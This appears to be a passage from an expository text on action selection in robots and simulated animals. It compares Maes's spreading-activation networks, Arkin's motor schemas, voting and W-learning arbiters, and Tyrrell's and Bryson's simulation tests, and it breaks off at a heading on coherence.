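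STRIPS also worked backward from a goal, but it produced an explicit list of steps. Maes's network selects one action at a time and recalculates after each. If somebody puts the board in the robot's hand, sand-board becomes executable at once, and no program has to check an old plan for steps that are no longer needed.

The drawback of this approach is that the network treats each condition separately. STRIPS kept track of how each action would change the world, so it could reject an order of steps in which one destroyed what another needed. Rhodes gives the example of a module for putting a ball in a box, which requires the agent to hold the ball and be within reach of the box. Both conditions send out activation at once. The agent may go to the box first, leave it to get the ball, and then return to the box before it has the ball, which can turn into a loop. Rhodes fixed this by letting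 the designer specify the order in which an agent should satisfy a module's conditions, which adds part of the plan by hand.

Maes's modules also lack variables. STRIPS could use one description of pushing a box for any box and any door, but a behaviour network that handles fifty tools may need fifty modules for picking them up. To reduce this problem, Maes identified objects by their role, such as "the nearest doorway". The lack of variables helps make the network fast, since the designer can work out every link before the agent starts to act.

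Maes describes action selection in the network as distributed and emergent. That is accurate for the activation levels, since no module contains the order of the steps or compares the goals. The last stage is more centralised. Scaling the activations requires summing them over all the modules, and the final choice requires comparing all the executable ones, so the network has a central selector in the same sense as a simple drive model. The network also relies on a shared list of which conditions are true, a very small world model that the sensors keep up to date.

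### From goals to drives

Maes gave artificial animals motivations in place of goals. Tyrrell reproduces one state of such a creature, with hunger at 95, thirst at 46 and fear at 80. It can see food but isn't next to it, and it has water within reach. Motivations send activation only to consummatory modules, such as eating and drinking. Hunger activates eating, which cannot run yet, and eating passes activation back to approaching the food. Thirst activates drinking, which can run immediately. If fear leads to no action, whether the creature walks to the food or drinks first depends on φ and γ.

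The preconditions work much like Tinbergen's gates. A starving creature with no food in sight can't eat or approach food, but activation spreads back from both behaviors to exploring, so it searches. The network handles a sated creature less well. It adds internal and external inputs, so food within reach gives eating some activation even when hunger is zero. The threshold keeps falling until a behavior runs, so the creature eats if no other behavior reaches the threshold first.

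Maes tested the algorithm on several example applications and reported that it pursued goals, took advantage of opportunities and favoured plans already under way. She also reported that, with a high enough threshold, it avoided choices that looked best only in the short term. These observations do not establish when such a network will succeed. Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, found several deficiencies when the network had to handle an animal's full range of needs.

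In *When Are Behaviour Networks Well-Behaved?*, Nebel and Lierler (2004) investigated why behaviour networks did well in robot soccer. They considered it impossible, in general, to predict whether such a network will behave well, but they identified conditions under which it will reach its goals whatever rule it uses to choose between actions. In *Goal-Converging Behavior Networks and Self-Solving Planning Domains*, they showed that the networks of several soccer teams met such conditions. Those teams' success is therefore weak evidence for spreading activation, because another way of choosing between the same modules would also have reached the goals, though perhaps more slowly.

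## Combining the modules' preferences instead of picking a winner

Maes's network, like a simple drive model, ends by giving one module full control. The main objection to this winner-take-all approach is that it discards the losing modules' information. In an example adapted from Tyrrell, an animal can see food worth 0.8 to the west, and food and water worth 0.6 each to the east. If it is slightly more hungry than thirsty, feeding wins and the animal walks west to the better food. Going east would have let it both eat and drink, but the drinking module lost, so its information about the water had no effect on the animal's direction.

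### Adding forces

Allen's Avoid module combined preferences in a small way when it added the push of obstacles to a heading. Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, made the same operation the basis of a robot's steering. Arkin calls each behaviour a motor schema. Its output is a velocity, which can be drawn as an arrow with a direction and a length. One schema's arrow points toward the goal and another's toward the middle of the sidewalk, and each obstacle that the robot detects gets its own copy of the avoidance schema. The robot adds the arrows and follows the total:

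**V** = **v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**ₙ

An obstacle of radius *R* pushes the robot directly away from its centre. When the robot is at distance *d* from the centre, the strength of the push is

*G* × (*S* − *d*) / (*S* − *R*)

where *S* is the distance at which the push begins and *G* is a gain that the designer sets. The push is zero beyond *S* and infinite inside the obstacle. Suppose *G* is 2, *S* is 5 metres and *R* is 1 metre, and the centre of the obstacle is 3 metres to the robot's right. The obstacle then pushes the robot left with a strength of 1. If the goal pulls it forward with a strength of 2, the robot moves forward and about 27 degrees to the left.

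Unlike subsumption, this design has no layers, and the set of active schemas changes as the robot moves. The strength of a response can also vary. In Arkin's simulations, once the robot's certainty that an obstacle existed passed 50 percent, *S* grew with that certainty, so the robot made a smaller detour around a doubtful obstacle than a definite one.

Arkin tried the method on a robot named HARV. It travelled down halls without a model of a hall, because its responses to the walls on both sides steered it toward the middle. It also steered around obstacles outdoors. Arkin describes these runs but gives no success rates.

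### Dead spots and oscillation

Sometimes the arrows cancel and the robot stops, much as Allen did in front of a wall. If an obstacle blocks the full width of a sidewalk, for example, one schema drives the robot forward, another pushes it back from the obstacle, and a third keeps it on the sidewalk, so it can't go around.

Arkin had several remedies. The sidewalk schema could weaken when the robot stopped, which let the robot leave the sidewalk, pass the obstacle and return. In a corridor that would have sent the robot into the wall, so there the schema kept its strength and the robot requested a new route. A noise schema added a small random push that was enough to move the robot off a point of exact balance. For dead ends, Arkin set a deadline, after which a planner worked out another route. In Arkin's full design, the planner chose points and the schemas handled the movement between them.

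The second standard failure is oscillation. In tight places HARV moved from side to side "in a dance-like motion". It needed two or three seconds to collect and process a set of sonar readings, so it was always reacting to slightly old data. Arkin expected faster processing to fix this.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, concluded that the method itself was at fault. They had developed a similar controller for CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot that travelled at up to 0.8 metres a second. For their tests they switched off its sonars and entered the obstacles in its map by hand, so sensor noise can't explain the results. CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly when one wall of a wide corridor jutted inward, but in a narrow corridor the same change caused swings that ended in a collision.

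They also derived a condition for stable travel down the middle of a corridor. If the push of the walls weakens with the square of distance, as it did on CARMEL, the condition is

*L*³ > 4*W*²*fV*(*T* + *τ*)

Here *L* is the distance from the centre line to each wall, *W* is the robot's width, *V* is its speed, and *f* is the strength of repulsion relative to attraction. *T* is the time between sensor readings and *τ* is the lag in the steering. With the settings from the CARMEL runs and a robot 0.8 metres wide, *L* must be more than about 0.84 metres, so the corridor must be at least twice as wide as the robot.

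The condition multiplies speed by delay, so a faster computer doesn't help if the robot speeds up by the same factor. HARV moved about 20 to 35 centimetres while it processed one set of readings. CARMEL reacted far sooner but travelled eight times as fast, so it still covered about 29 centimetres during its combined delay. Arkin also noted that driving faster would make the swaying worse. No computer can remove *τ*, the part of the delay that depends on the robot's mass. Koren and Borenstein abandoned the method and developed a different one.

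### What an average leaves out

Koren and Borenstein found another failure at doorways. Each side of the door frame pushes the robot away, and the sum of the two pushes points straight back from the opening. The robot may turn away from a gap it could fit through, because the sum contains no information about the gap.

Averaging commands can even cause a collision. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and one module calls for a turn of 30 degrees to the left while another calls for 30 degrees to the right. Either turn would avoid the obstacle, but their average is zero degrees, which takes the robot directly into it. Picking one of the two commands, even at random, would be better. Each command gives only the module's first choice, so the average can't reflect which other directions each module would accept, or that both rule out going straight.

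### Scoring every option

David Payton had built a controller that chose between behaviours by priority, and Arkin had criticised it for having no way to combine the behaviours' results. In 1989 Julio Rosenblatt and Payton proposed that each module should instead score every available action, with positive numbers in favour of the action and negative numbers against it.

In the example below, module A looks for open space and finds the most on the left. Module B looks for a short route to the goal, and the shortest one passes the obstacle on the right.

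| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Module B | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.6 |

The robot goes right because that direction has the highest total. Each module gives its first choice 1.0, so comparing only the top scores would produce a tie. The totals also include the second choices, and module A gives right 0.6 while module B gives left only 0.5. Going straight, which is what averaging the two first choices would produce, has by far the lowest total.

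Now suppose the robot can also make a wider turn to the right, which both modules score at 0.9. The total is 1.8, so the robot takes the wide turn, although neither module ranks it first. A controller that uses only the modules' first choices can't select such an action, which is called a compromise candidate.

Rosenblatt later developed this idea into the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN. Its behaviours send votes for and against possible actions to a central arbiter, which combines them according to the behaviours' priorities (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*). In *DAMN* (1997), Rosenblatt stresses that the arbiter can consider several goals at once "without the need to average commands". The arbiter selects actions centrally, but it needs no information about why a module voted as it did.

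DAMN ran on several mobile robots. Rosenblatt (1997), in a thesis also titled *DAMN*, lists systems that followed roads, drove across open country, followed routes on a map, and avoided obstacles while a person steered remotely. Some of their modules came from Carnegie Mellon and others from elsewhere. This is good evidence that modules from different builders can share one arbiter, but weaker evidence that voting works better than picking a single winner, because the list doesn't compare the two methods on the same robot.

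### Free-flow hierarchies

Rosenblatt and Payton arranged their scoring units in a hierarchy. Unlike the centres in Tinbergen's hierarchy, every unit stays active and passes positive or negative preferences to the units below it. Actions compete only at the bottom, when the body can't perform them together. Tyrrell called this a free-flow hierarchy and adapted it to a simulated animal.

Suppose the animal's den is to the north and a possible mate is to the east. With invented numbers, the preferences reach the movement units like this:

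| | North | North-east | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach den | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Approach mate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The animal chooses north-east, a compromise candidate. In Tinbergen's hierarchy, reproduction would have suppressed sleep near the top, and the animal would have gone east.

Rosenblatt and Payton let the designer choose how a unit combines its inputs. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, lists what Tyrrell changed. One new rule treated the strongest input in favour of a unit and the strongest input against it separately, and it worked much better than simple addition. A likely reason is that addition gives too much weight to the number of inputs. Five poor patches of food to the west could outweigh one excellent patch to the east, even though the animal can eat at only one patch at a time.

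Tyrrell also added penalties for rewards that were far away or uncertain, so the animal could prefer a small meal nearby to a large one it only dimly remembered. Tyrrell then made the network distinguish between appetitive and consummatory actions. The resulting design did best of the five Tyrrell tested.

### Letting the module with most to lose decide

Tyrrell set the strengths in this network by hand. Mark Humphrys, at the University of Cambridge, wanted modules to learn their scores from experience. His *W-learning* (1995) combined Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, with Brooks's idea of several parts that can each run the robot alone. Each module has its own rewards, such as a point for picking up dirt. It learns a value *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*), which estimates the total reward module *i* will get if the robot takes action *a* in situation *x*, with later rewards counting for less.

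The obvious rule is to obey the module with the highest value. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where this does badly:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Module 1 has the highest value, 1.1, so the robot takes action 1 and module 2 gets nothing. Action 2 would have given module 1 only 0.1 less and module 2 0.9 more.

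Humphrys's rule, W-learning, compares losses instead. If *a*ᵢ is module *i*'s preferred action and *a*ₖ is the action of the module currently in the lead, module *i*'s loss is

*W*ᵢ = *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) − *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ₖ)

and the module with the largest *W* gets control. In the example, module 2 would lose 0.9 and module 1 would lose 0.1, so module 2 wins and the robot takes action 2.

Raising all of module 2's values would also produce action 2 here. But Humphrys points out in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* that the two modules' positions may be reversed in another situation, where the higher values would make module 2 even less likely to give way.

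A module that cannot evaluate another module's actions in advance learns *W* from experience. When it loses, it compares what happened with the reward it had predicted from its own action. Only the losers update their *W*. A winner loses no reward, because its own action is executed, so if it updated too, its *W* would sink toward zero until another module overtook it, and the lead would keep changing.

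When all the modules choose from the same set of actions, they can decide within one time step which of them acts. A randomly chosen module starts as leader with a *W* of zero. The others calculate their losses, and the one with the largest loss becomes leader if that loss exceeds the current leader's *W*. This repeats until no module can replace the leader. With eight modules, the process took an average of 2.3 rounds.

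### When losses and totals disagree

When two modules each propose one action, this rule always picks the same action as adding the scores, apart from ties. In the left-or-right example, module A would lose 0.4 if the robot went right, and module B would lose 0.5 if the robot went left. Module B would lose more, so it wins and the robot goes right, as it did when the scores were added.

With more modules, the two methods can choose different actions. Suppose one module would lose 0.5 if the robot took action B, and three others would lose 0.3 each if it took action A. Adding the scores favours action B, because its total loss is 0.5 rather than 0.9. W-learning favours action A, because it avoids the largest individual loss, 0.5. Humphrys accepts in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that the number of modules on each side doesn't count.

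W-learning also considers only the actions that some module has proposed, so it would miss the wide right turn. Humphrys therefore describes a purer version, which checks every action and takes the one whose worst individual loss is smallest:

choose the *a* that minimises maxᵢ [*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) − *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*)]

Each module loses only 0.1 from the wide turn, so this rule selects it. Even with only two modules, the rule can still select a different action than adding scores would. If one action causes losses of 0 and 0.5 and another causes losses of 0.3 and 0.3, adding scores selects the first because its total loss is smaller, while Humphrys's rule selects the second.

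Humphrys argues that adding scores is risky when there are many modules. The mild preferences of most modules can outweigh those of one facing a situation it can never recover from. The robot may also switch between goals so often that it completes none. These are reasonable worries, but the opposite rule, which favors the module with the most to lose, also has a drawback, since that module can impose a slightly smaller loss on any number of others.

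Humphrys's experiments don't settle the question, because they didn't test adding the modules' preferences together. They used a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. The scores are points per 100 steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
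| W-learning, each module sensing only its own part of the situation | 13.4 |
| W-learning, each module learning *W* for the full situation | 14.9 |
| Highest value wins | 15.3 |
| W-learning settled within each time step | 18.2 |

Comparing losses gave the best result, but the crude rule of obeying the highest value came second and beat two versions of W-learning. Humphrys's explanation is that the house seldom produced conflicts like the two-action example. If two actions were almost equally good for one module, they were usually moves in similar directions, so they were almost equally good for the other module too.

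### The case for a single winner

Every method that combines scores assumes that a point from one module is worth the same as a point from another. Suppose the designer of module A had used a scale 1.5 times as large. Its scores for left and right would be 1.5 and 0.9, the totals would be 2.0 and 1.9, and the robot would go left instead of right, even though the obstacle and the goal were the same. Comparing losses also reverses the choice, because module A would now lose 0.6 while module B would still lose 0.5.

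Learning the scores doesn't remove this problem. In Humphrys's house robot, modules with larger rewards had more influence, so somebody had to decide how large each reward should be. Humphrys used an evolutionary search, which tried many combinations and kept those that did best on the task as a whole. The best combination gave a reward of 1.00 for identifying a person and 0.01 for reaching the plug. The search needed an overall measure of success, although the modules ran without one. The learned values also have a second weakness, because each module estimates them as if the robot will follow that module's preferences from then on. A later theorem on adding the values addresses this weakness.

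Arkin's gains were similarly hard to set. Getting HARV through a doorway took "some finesse", with one gain set at 1.3, another at 0.7, and the robot aimed at the wall at 45 degrees.

Picking a winner avoids this problem only if the ranking is fixed, as it was in Allen, where the designer decided which module came first but not by how much. A drive model also needs a common scale, because it compares hunger with thirst. Adding 0.5 to all of one module's scores can change which module wins in a drive model, but it doesn't affect the combining methods, because the order of the totals and each module's losses stay the same. The drive model's advantage is that it needs only one number from each module, whereas a voting system needs one for every action.

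Bryson defends picking a single winner on different grounds, arguing that it makes the agent easier to build. If all the goals stay active, the designer has to consider how each might interfere with every action. If the agent attends to one goal at a time, and a more urgent goal can interrupt it, most of those combinations never arise. Bryson accepts that such an agent will miss some compromise candidates.

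Some compromises have little value. Suppose the den is 10 metres north of the animal and the mate is 10 metres east. Going straight to the mate and then to the den covers about 24 metres. If the animal instead heads north-east to the point midway between them before turning to the mate, the trip covers about 28 metres. The compromise looked best because each step north-east brought both goals closer, but the animal has to visit them one after the other. The detour might still be worthwhile if the mate were likely to wander off, since the animal would then be closer to the den.

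## Tests that compared the designs on one task

The situations an animal faces over its life determine how often a compromise helps rather than wastes time. Tyrrell therefore built a simulated world and had five designs control the same animal in it.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

The animal is a male omnivore that lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with a den near the centre. A day lasts 500 time steps, a third of them at night, and no animal can live longer than ten days. The positions of the food, water, cover and hazards change from run to run.

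Tyrrell divided the animal's life into 13 sub-problems. The animal has to find food and water, control its temperature, clean itself, escape predators, look out for predators, stay near cover, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep out of the way of animals that might injure it by accident, stay off the edge of the grid, keep track of its position, sleep in its den and find mates. At each step it performs one of 35 actions. Twenty-four are walking, running or looking in one of eight directions, and the rest include drinking, freezing and courting.

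The animal never correctly perceives anything more than three squares away, and at night it perceives nothing outside its own square. In one of Tyrrell's examples, an animal standing in cover and looking straight toward a predator, with more vegetation in between, has a 26 percent chance of perceiving it correctly. The animal also sometimes perceives a predator that isn't there. Its estimate of its own position gets worse as it walks, and it may fail to find its den before dark.

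A design's score is the number of times the animal mates before it dies. Tyrrell could not compare single decisions with the best possible ones, because the world has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ states, too many to calculate the best action in each. Counting matings rewards designs that balance mating with survival, since pursuing mates leaves less time for staying alive, and an animal that dies early has fewer chances to mate.

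Balancing the sub-problems is hard. Tyrrell used a drive model to measure how much of the animal's time each one needs. Sleep takes 33 percent, the three predator-related sub-problems together take 30 percent, water takes 15 percent and food takes 10 percent. With the smaller needs included, survival alone requires 109 percent of the animal's time, and the animal does best if it also spends about 14 percent on reproduction. It therefore always has to neglect something, unless one action can serve two needs.

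The number of matings in a single life depends heavily on luck. With the drive model in the standard world, the standard deviation was 6.42 matings, almost as large as the average of 6.44. Tyrrell calculated that about 1,500 runs would give an average accurate to within 5 percent, and ran each design about 1,650 times in each of four worlds, or about 6,600 runs per design. The four were the standard world, one with altered perception, one with less reliable navigation and a smaller memory for places, and one in which actions failed more often and had different effects on the animal's energy and visibility.

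### The scores

Tyrrell tested a drive model, Lorenz's reservoir model, Maes's spreading-activation network, an extended version of Rosenblatt and Payton's voting network, and a rigid hierarchy like Tinbergen's, in which one unit wins at every level.

| Design | Standard | Perception altered | Navigation altered | Movement altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
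| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The best evidence on combining preferences comes from comparing the voting network with the rigid hierarchy. Tyrrell built the hierarchy with the same lower units, connections and weights as the voting network, but calculated its top level as in the drive model and let only the strongest preference count. The animal mated about a quarter less often with the hierarchy than with the voting network. The gap varied a great deal between worlds. It was largest in the world with altered movement, and small enough to be due to chance in the world with altered perception. Without the altered-movement world, the voting network's lead over the hierarchy falls from 36 percent to 19 percent. The difference between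 the averages for the drive model and the rigid hierarchy could also be due to chance.

Tyrrell set the parameters by hand because an automatic search with genetic algorithms had failed. The search failed partly because some designs had several hundred parameters and partly because the best value for one drive depended on all the others. Tyrrell spent about the same time tuning each design but could not guarantee that any was at its best. Tyrrell therefore compares the simulation to a canary in a coal mine. A bad score may mean that something is wrong, but the researcher still has to find the cause and show that it would matter outside this one world.

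### A network that never stopped walking

The first version of Rosenblatt and Payton's network scored zero. Each unit added up the preferences it received, and the units for walking received the most. Approaching food, returning to the den, looking for a mate and many other activities all involve walking, whereas only hunger supports eating. The animal walked about until it died, and hardly ever ate, drank or mated.

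Adding up the preferences for a step overstates its value in two ways. First, suppose a hungry animal sees food to the west, remembers other food there and might also explore in that direction. All three preferences come from the same hunger, which the first meal may satisfy. Second, suppose a mate, a pool and some shade all lie to the north-east. These serve different needs, but a predator may well interrupt the animal before it reaches all three, and by then it may have cooled down.

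Tyrrell first tried heavy penalties on appetitive actions, but the animal still walked too often, and when starving it ignored food that it could clearly see. Milder penalties worked when combined with a new rule that set each unit's activation between its strongest input and the sum of its inputs. Tyrrell admits that the rule is "something of a fudge". Plain addition gave the worst result of all, so the score of 8.31 is evidence for a voting network with these additions, not for voting in general.

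### Why Maes's network failed

With Maes's network, the animal mated about once in every four lives. Tyrrell tried four versions, and each repair exposed another fault.

The first version followed Maes's rules exactly, including the one that divides a goal's activation among all the modules that can achieve it. If two modules can achieve the same goal, each gets half as much activation as a module that is the only one for its goal, even though both are just as useful. The animal drank often but never cleaned itself or approached cover. Tyrrell removed this division.

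The next problem was dividing activation by the length of the receiving module's list. Suppose one module serves a goal with a strength of 1.0, and another serves two goals with strengths of 1.0 and 0.2. The second module does more good, but averaging its inputs gives it only 0.6. Tyrrell removed this division too, both for activation from goals and for activation that modules pass backward.

The third version had a fault that Tyrrell could not repair in a principled way. When no food is within reach, the modules for eating grain, eating fruit and pouncing on prey all pass activation back to the module for approaching food. Adding these three inputs counts the same hunger three times, and approaching food nearly always won in the tests. Dividing the sum by three would correct this, but it would be wrong for the module for exploring, which receives activation from hunger, thirst and the urge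 to mate, and serves all three needs. The activation carries no record of which goal it came from, so the network can't treat the two cases differently.

This happens because Maes chose to send activation from motivations only to consummatory modules, such as eating, which then pass it back to appetitive ones, such as searching. In the drive model and the voting network, hunger can act directly on both. Tyrrell's fourth version of Maes's network averaged the results with and without division.

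The animal still seldom ate or drank, even with food or water in front of it. Suppose it is equally hungry and thirsty, with food in its own square and water visible a short way off. It should eat first. But the drinking module cannot run yet, so it passes activation back to the module for approaching water, which passes some forward again. These two modules keep strengthening each other, while the eating module, which is ready to run, gets no such reinforcement. The table below uses the weights from the earlier sanding example, φ = 40 and γ = 100, with both goals at full strength, and omits the step that scales all the activations.

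| | Approach water | Drink | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input per round | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| After round 1 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| After round 2 | 180 | 216 | 280 |
| After round 3 | 436 | 388 | 420 |

After three rounds, approaching water has overtaken eating, and the animal walks away from its food. Tyrrell calculated that the switch takes at most five rounds, whatever the values of φ, γ and the goals.

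If the scaling step brings the average activation down to 25 after every round, as in the sanding example, eating stays ahead because little of the exchanged activation carries over to the next round. The feedback therefore looks less inevitable than Tyrrell's calculation suggests. But Tyrrell also tried many parameter settings for the network in the full simulation, and none fixed the animal's behavior.

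Tyrrell found other weaknesses that these faults may have hidden. The network's conditions are either true or false, so a puddle counts for as much as a lake. The network also resets a module's activation to zero after the module runs, which makes the animal less likely to take a second mouthful.

In the 1994 article on Maes's network, Tyrrell blamed central parts of the design for its trouble with animal-like problems, but limited the criticism to those problems. The test did not contradict Maes's good results on tasks that need a sequence of steps. An animal has many more competing needs than those tasks involve, and can meet most of them in several ways.

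Tyrrell may not have treated the two networks evenly. He repaired small faults but left any that would require changing a design's central idea. He gave the voting network penalties and a new rule for combining inputs, which took it from zero to first place. He also changed the division rules in Maes's network, but ruled out a direct connection from hunger to searching. The distinction is defensible, because the routing of activation is central to Maes's design, while Rosenblatt and Payton had left their combining rule open. But the final scores partly reflect how much repair each design's description allowed.

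### Reservoirs and single winners

At first, the reservoirs in Lorenz's model did not track the animal's needs well. The reproduction reservoir filled for so long between matings that it outweighed the danger from predators. One mouthful of food emptied the hunger reservoir, so the animal stopped eating and did something else. Tyrrell capped the reservoirs, let eating drain them only partly, and stopped them filling overnight.

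These changes helped, but a reservoir's level still depended on the animal's past thirst as well as its current thirst, so two animals equally short of water could have very different levels. No single setting of the inflow and outflow worked for a whole life, because the animal finds water more easily once it knows where the pools are. Tyrrell noticed one advantage, that this animal seemed more single-minded than the others and was good at finishing a sequence of actions it had begun.

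With the naive first version of the drive model, the animal walked past good food unless hunger was already its strongest drive. Making the drives also depend on the sight of food and water largely fixed this. The ethologist David McFarland had suggested that minor needs such as grooming might never win in a drive model. This did not happen, because Tyrrell could adjust the drives until each won about as often as it should.

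Like the rigid hierarchy, the drive model still missed compromise candidates, which are actions that serve more than one need. In one of Tyrrell's examples, there is a hazard to the north and food to the west. If avoiding the hazard takes priority, the animal heads south, directly away from it. Walking west would have been just as safe and would have brought it closer to food.

### Fourteen requirements

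From these faults, Tyrrell drew up a list of fourteen requirements for any future design. They fall into four groups:

- Needs. A design must handle every type of sub-problem, including those that only rule actions out, and the strength of a need such as thirst must follow the present shortage.
- Timing. The animal should persist with an activity for a while after another need has become slightly stronger, and it should tend to finish sequences that it has begun. It should also interrupt them in an emergency and take rare opportunities.
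- Fair competition. Other things being equal, a consummatory action should beat an appetitive one, both within one need and between different needs. A module should not lose merely because it serves several goals or has few inputs.
- Information. Sensors should report amounts and not just true or false, and the designer should be free to combine stimuli by any formula. No need should shut out the others before the final choice of action, the design should combine their preferences, and it should be able to choose compromise candidates.

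The list is useful for checking a design, but it is not an independent standard. Tyrrell wrote it after seeing which designs failed, and the last three requirements all describe one feature of the winning network. Tyrrell says that network has nothing built in to make the animal persist or finish what it starts. The animal still shows some persistence, because food looks more attractive the closer it is.

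### Bryson's rerun

In 2000, Bryson ran the same simulation with a design called Edmund, which handles one drive at a time. At each step, Edmund picks the highest-ranked drive whose trigger is present, so a predator can interrupt mating and a mate can interrupt a meal. Each drive has a similar, shorter list of actions. Two of the drives, returning home and looking around for predators, become inactive for at least five cycles after they act so that lower-ranked drives can act.

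Bryson began with a program concerned only with mating. If a mate in the animal's square had responded to courtship, the animal mated. If there was a mate it hadn't courted yet, it courted her, and otherwise it went looking for one. The animal survived for less than half a day on average but mated slightly more than twice. In the standard world, Maes's network had averaged 0.16 matings, and even Lorenz's model, which also provided for survival, had averaged only 2.39. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an animal died young, since it may have lived for days and missed chances to mate.

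Adding drives for survival brought Edmund to about 65 percent of the voting network's score. Bryson then watched the animal step by step. Catlike predators often killed it while it stood frozen, so Bryson stopped it from freezing near them. It also stayed in shelter too much, and after Bryson corrected that, it wandered too far and got lost. It also walked off cliffs while pursuing mates.

Imagined predators were harder to deal with. If the animal fled from everything that might be a predator, false alarms kept interrupting its pursuit of mates, but if it ignored weak signs, a real predator soon killed it. The best setting depended on several thresholds at once, so Bryson ran 4,400 trials with random values for six of them, retested the most promising sets, and kept the best, which raised the score by 25 percent.

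The final results, with Tyrrell's original food supply and with much less food, were as follows:

| World | Edmund | Voting network | Edmund, scarce food | Voting network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Perception altered | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Navigation altered | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Movement altered | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

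With the original food supply, Edmund did significantly better than the voting network in three worlds and significantly worse in the fourth. Its overall lead, about 8.5 to 8.3, was not significant. The altered-movement world, which had contributed much to the voting network's lead in Tyrrell's tests, again suited that network best. Bryson found that running and mating use much less energy in that world.

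When food was scarce, Edmund did much better overall than the voting network. In the standard world, scarcity cut the voting network's matings by about 40 percent and Edmund's by about 10 percent. But in the altered-navigation world, Edmund did better with little food than with plenty. This may be because an animal with less food nearby moves around more and meets more mates. If so, scarce food does not simply make the test harder.

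### A simpler controller

Edmund, which picks a single winner, is clearly simpler than the voting network, as Bryson expected, but any difference in their scores is much less clear. Edmund has 26 thresholds, and all but six take one of four standard values. The voting network has 264 weights. Most are 1 or −1, but the other 75 take 37 different values. Programming Edmund took about six days spread over three weeks, and the many test runs also took considerable time.

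The number of thresholds understates the work of designing Edmund, because a designer also has to order its drives and write the routines they call. One of these routines combines several perceptions to choose a direction when the animal pursues a mate or runs from a predator. Bryson changed the routine for pursuing mates so that it also took account of cliffs and passing animals. Edmund acts on one drive at a time, but in such cases its choice of direction still reflects more than one concern. The experiment therefore suggests that combining information in a few places, where the designer knows it matters, can work about as well as combining it everywhere. It doesn't show that an animal can do without combining information.

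The advantage in tuning also shifted to Edmund in the rerun. Tyrrell had divided the time about equally among the five designs, but Bryson improved Edmund over thousands of trials and reports no similar effort for the voting network, whose code came directly from Tyrrell. For the altered-movement world, Bryson read the simulator's code, concluded that the animal was probably grazing too long or making itself too visible, and changed Edmund to correct this. Edmund's narrow lead in the original worlds is therefore weak evidence that it chooses actions better. The scarce-food results are stronger evidence, because Bryson doesn't report adjusting either design for those worlds.

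### Designs and conditions left out

Tyrrell did not test the subsumption architecture because he saw it as a way of building a controller that doesn't specify how to combine stimuli or choose between needs. Someone could use it to build a drive model, for example. Bryson doesn't take a position on this argument but points out that the voting network has much in common with subsumption, including modules that all run at once. Edmund also resembles subsumption in that its drives have fixed ranks. Edmund's success suggests that fixed ranks can cope with many needs if each drive has a well-chosen trigger, but neither experiment tested a controller like Allen's.

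All the scores also come from one simulated species. Tyrrell left out nearly all social life, because scoring it would have required assumptions about how other animals behave. The designs could not learn from experience, and slow computation did not lower their scores, though it had been one of the main reasons for building robots without planners. Bryson defends the use of a simulation by arguing that no earlier robot experiment had involved so many competing goals.

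Bryson later took a more favourable view of spreading activation in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (2008). Bryson still held, citing Tyrrell, that it scales too poorly to choose among all of an agent's actions, but now considered it workable for choosing among a short list of drives or emotions. This fits Tyrrell's diagnosis, since the faults in Maes's network arose where many modules shared goals and passed activation to one another. Bryson had also found that ranks and triggers were not enough for agents that have to divide a whole day between very different goals. These agents kept switching between activities unless they had drives whose levels lasted from one moment to the next.

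## Coherence: when competing drives act like one agent

The agents that Bryson found switching back and forth all day lacked what Brooks called coherence. Around 1990, Brooks, in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, set three standards for a robot that has to choose among many behaviours:

- Coherence. An observer should see consistent actions and goals. The robot should not switch rapidly between inconsistent behaviours, or run two at once that interfere so badly that neither works.
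- Salience. The active behaviours should suit the situation. The robot should recharge when its batteries are low, not when they are full.
- Adequacy. The robot should achieve its designer's long-term goals. A floor-cleaning robot should get the floor clean, besides doing whatever else that requires.

A robot can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a robot that sat in a corner all day would be coherent but not adequate. The standards also don't specify a mechanism, and Brooks admitted in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that no theory connected them to the choice between a central and a distributed selector, or between fixed and changeable priorities.

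Decision theorists use "coherence" differently, to mean that an agent's choices fit together as though it were maximising a single quantity. Suppose an animal will walk 20 steps for a berry and give up two berries to avoid a particular risk. Other things being equal, it should then be willing to walk about 40 steps to avoid that risk. If it refuses to walk even ten, its trade-offs are inconsistent, even if its behaviour looks smooth.

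### Starving between food and water

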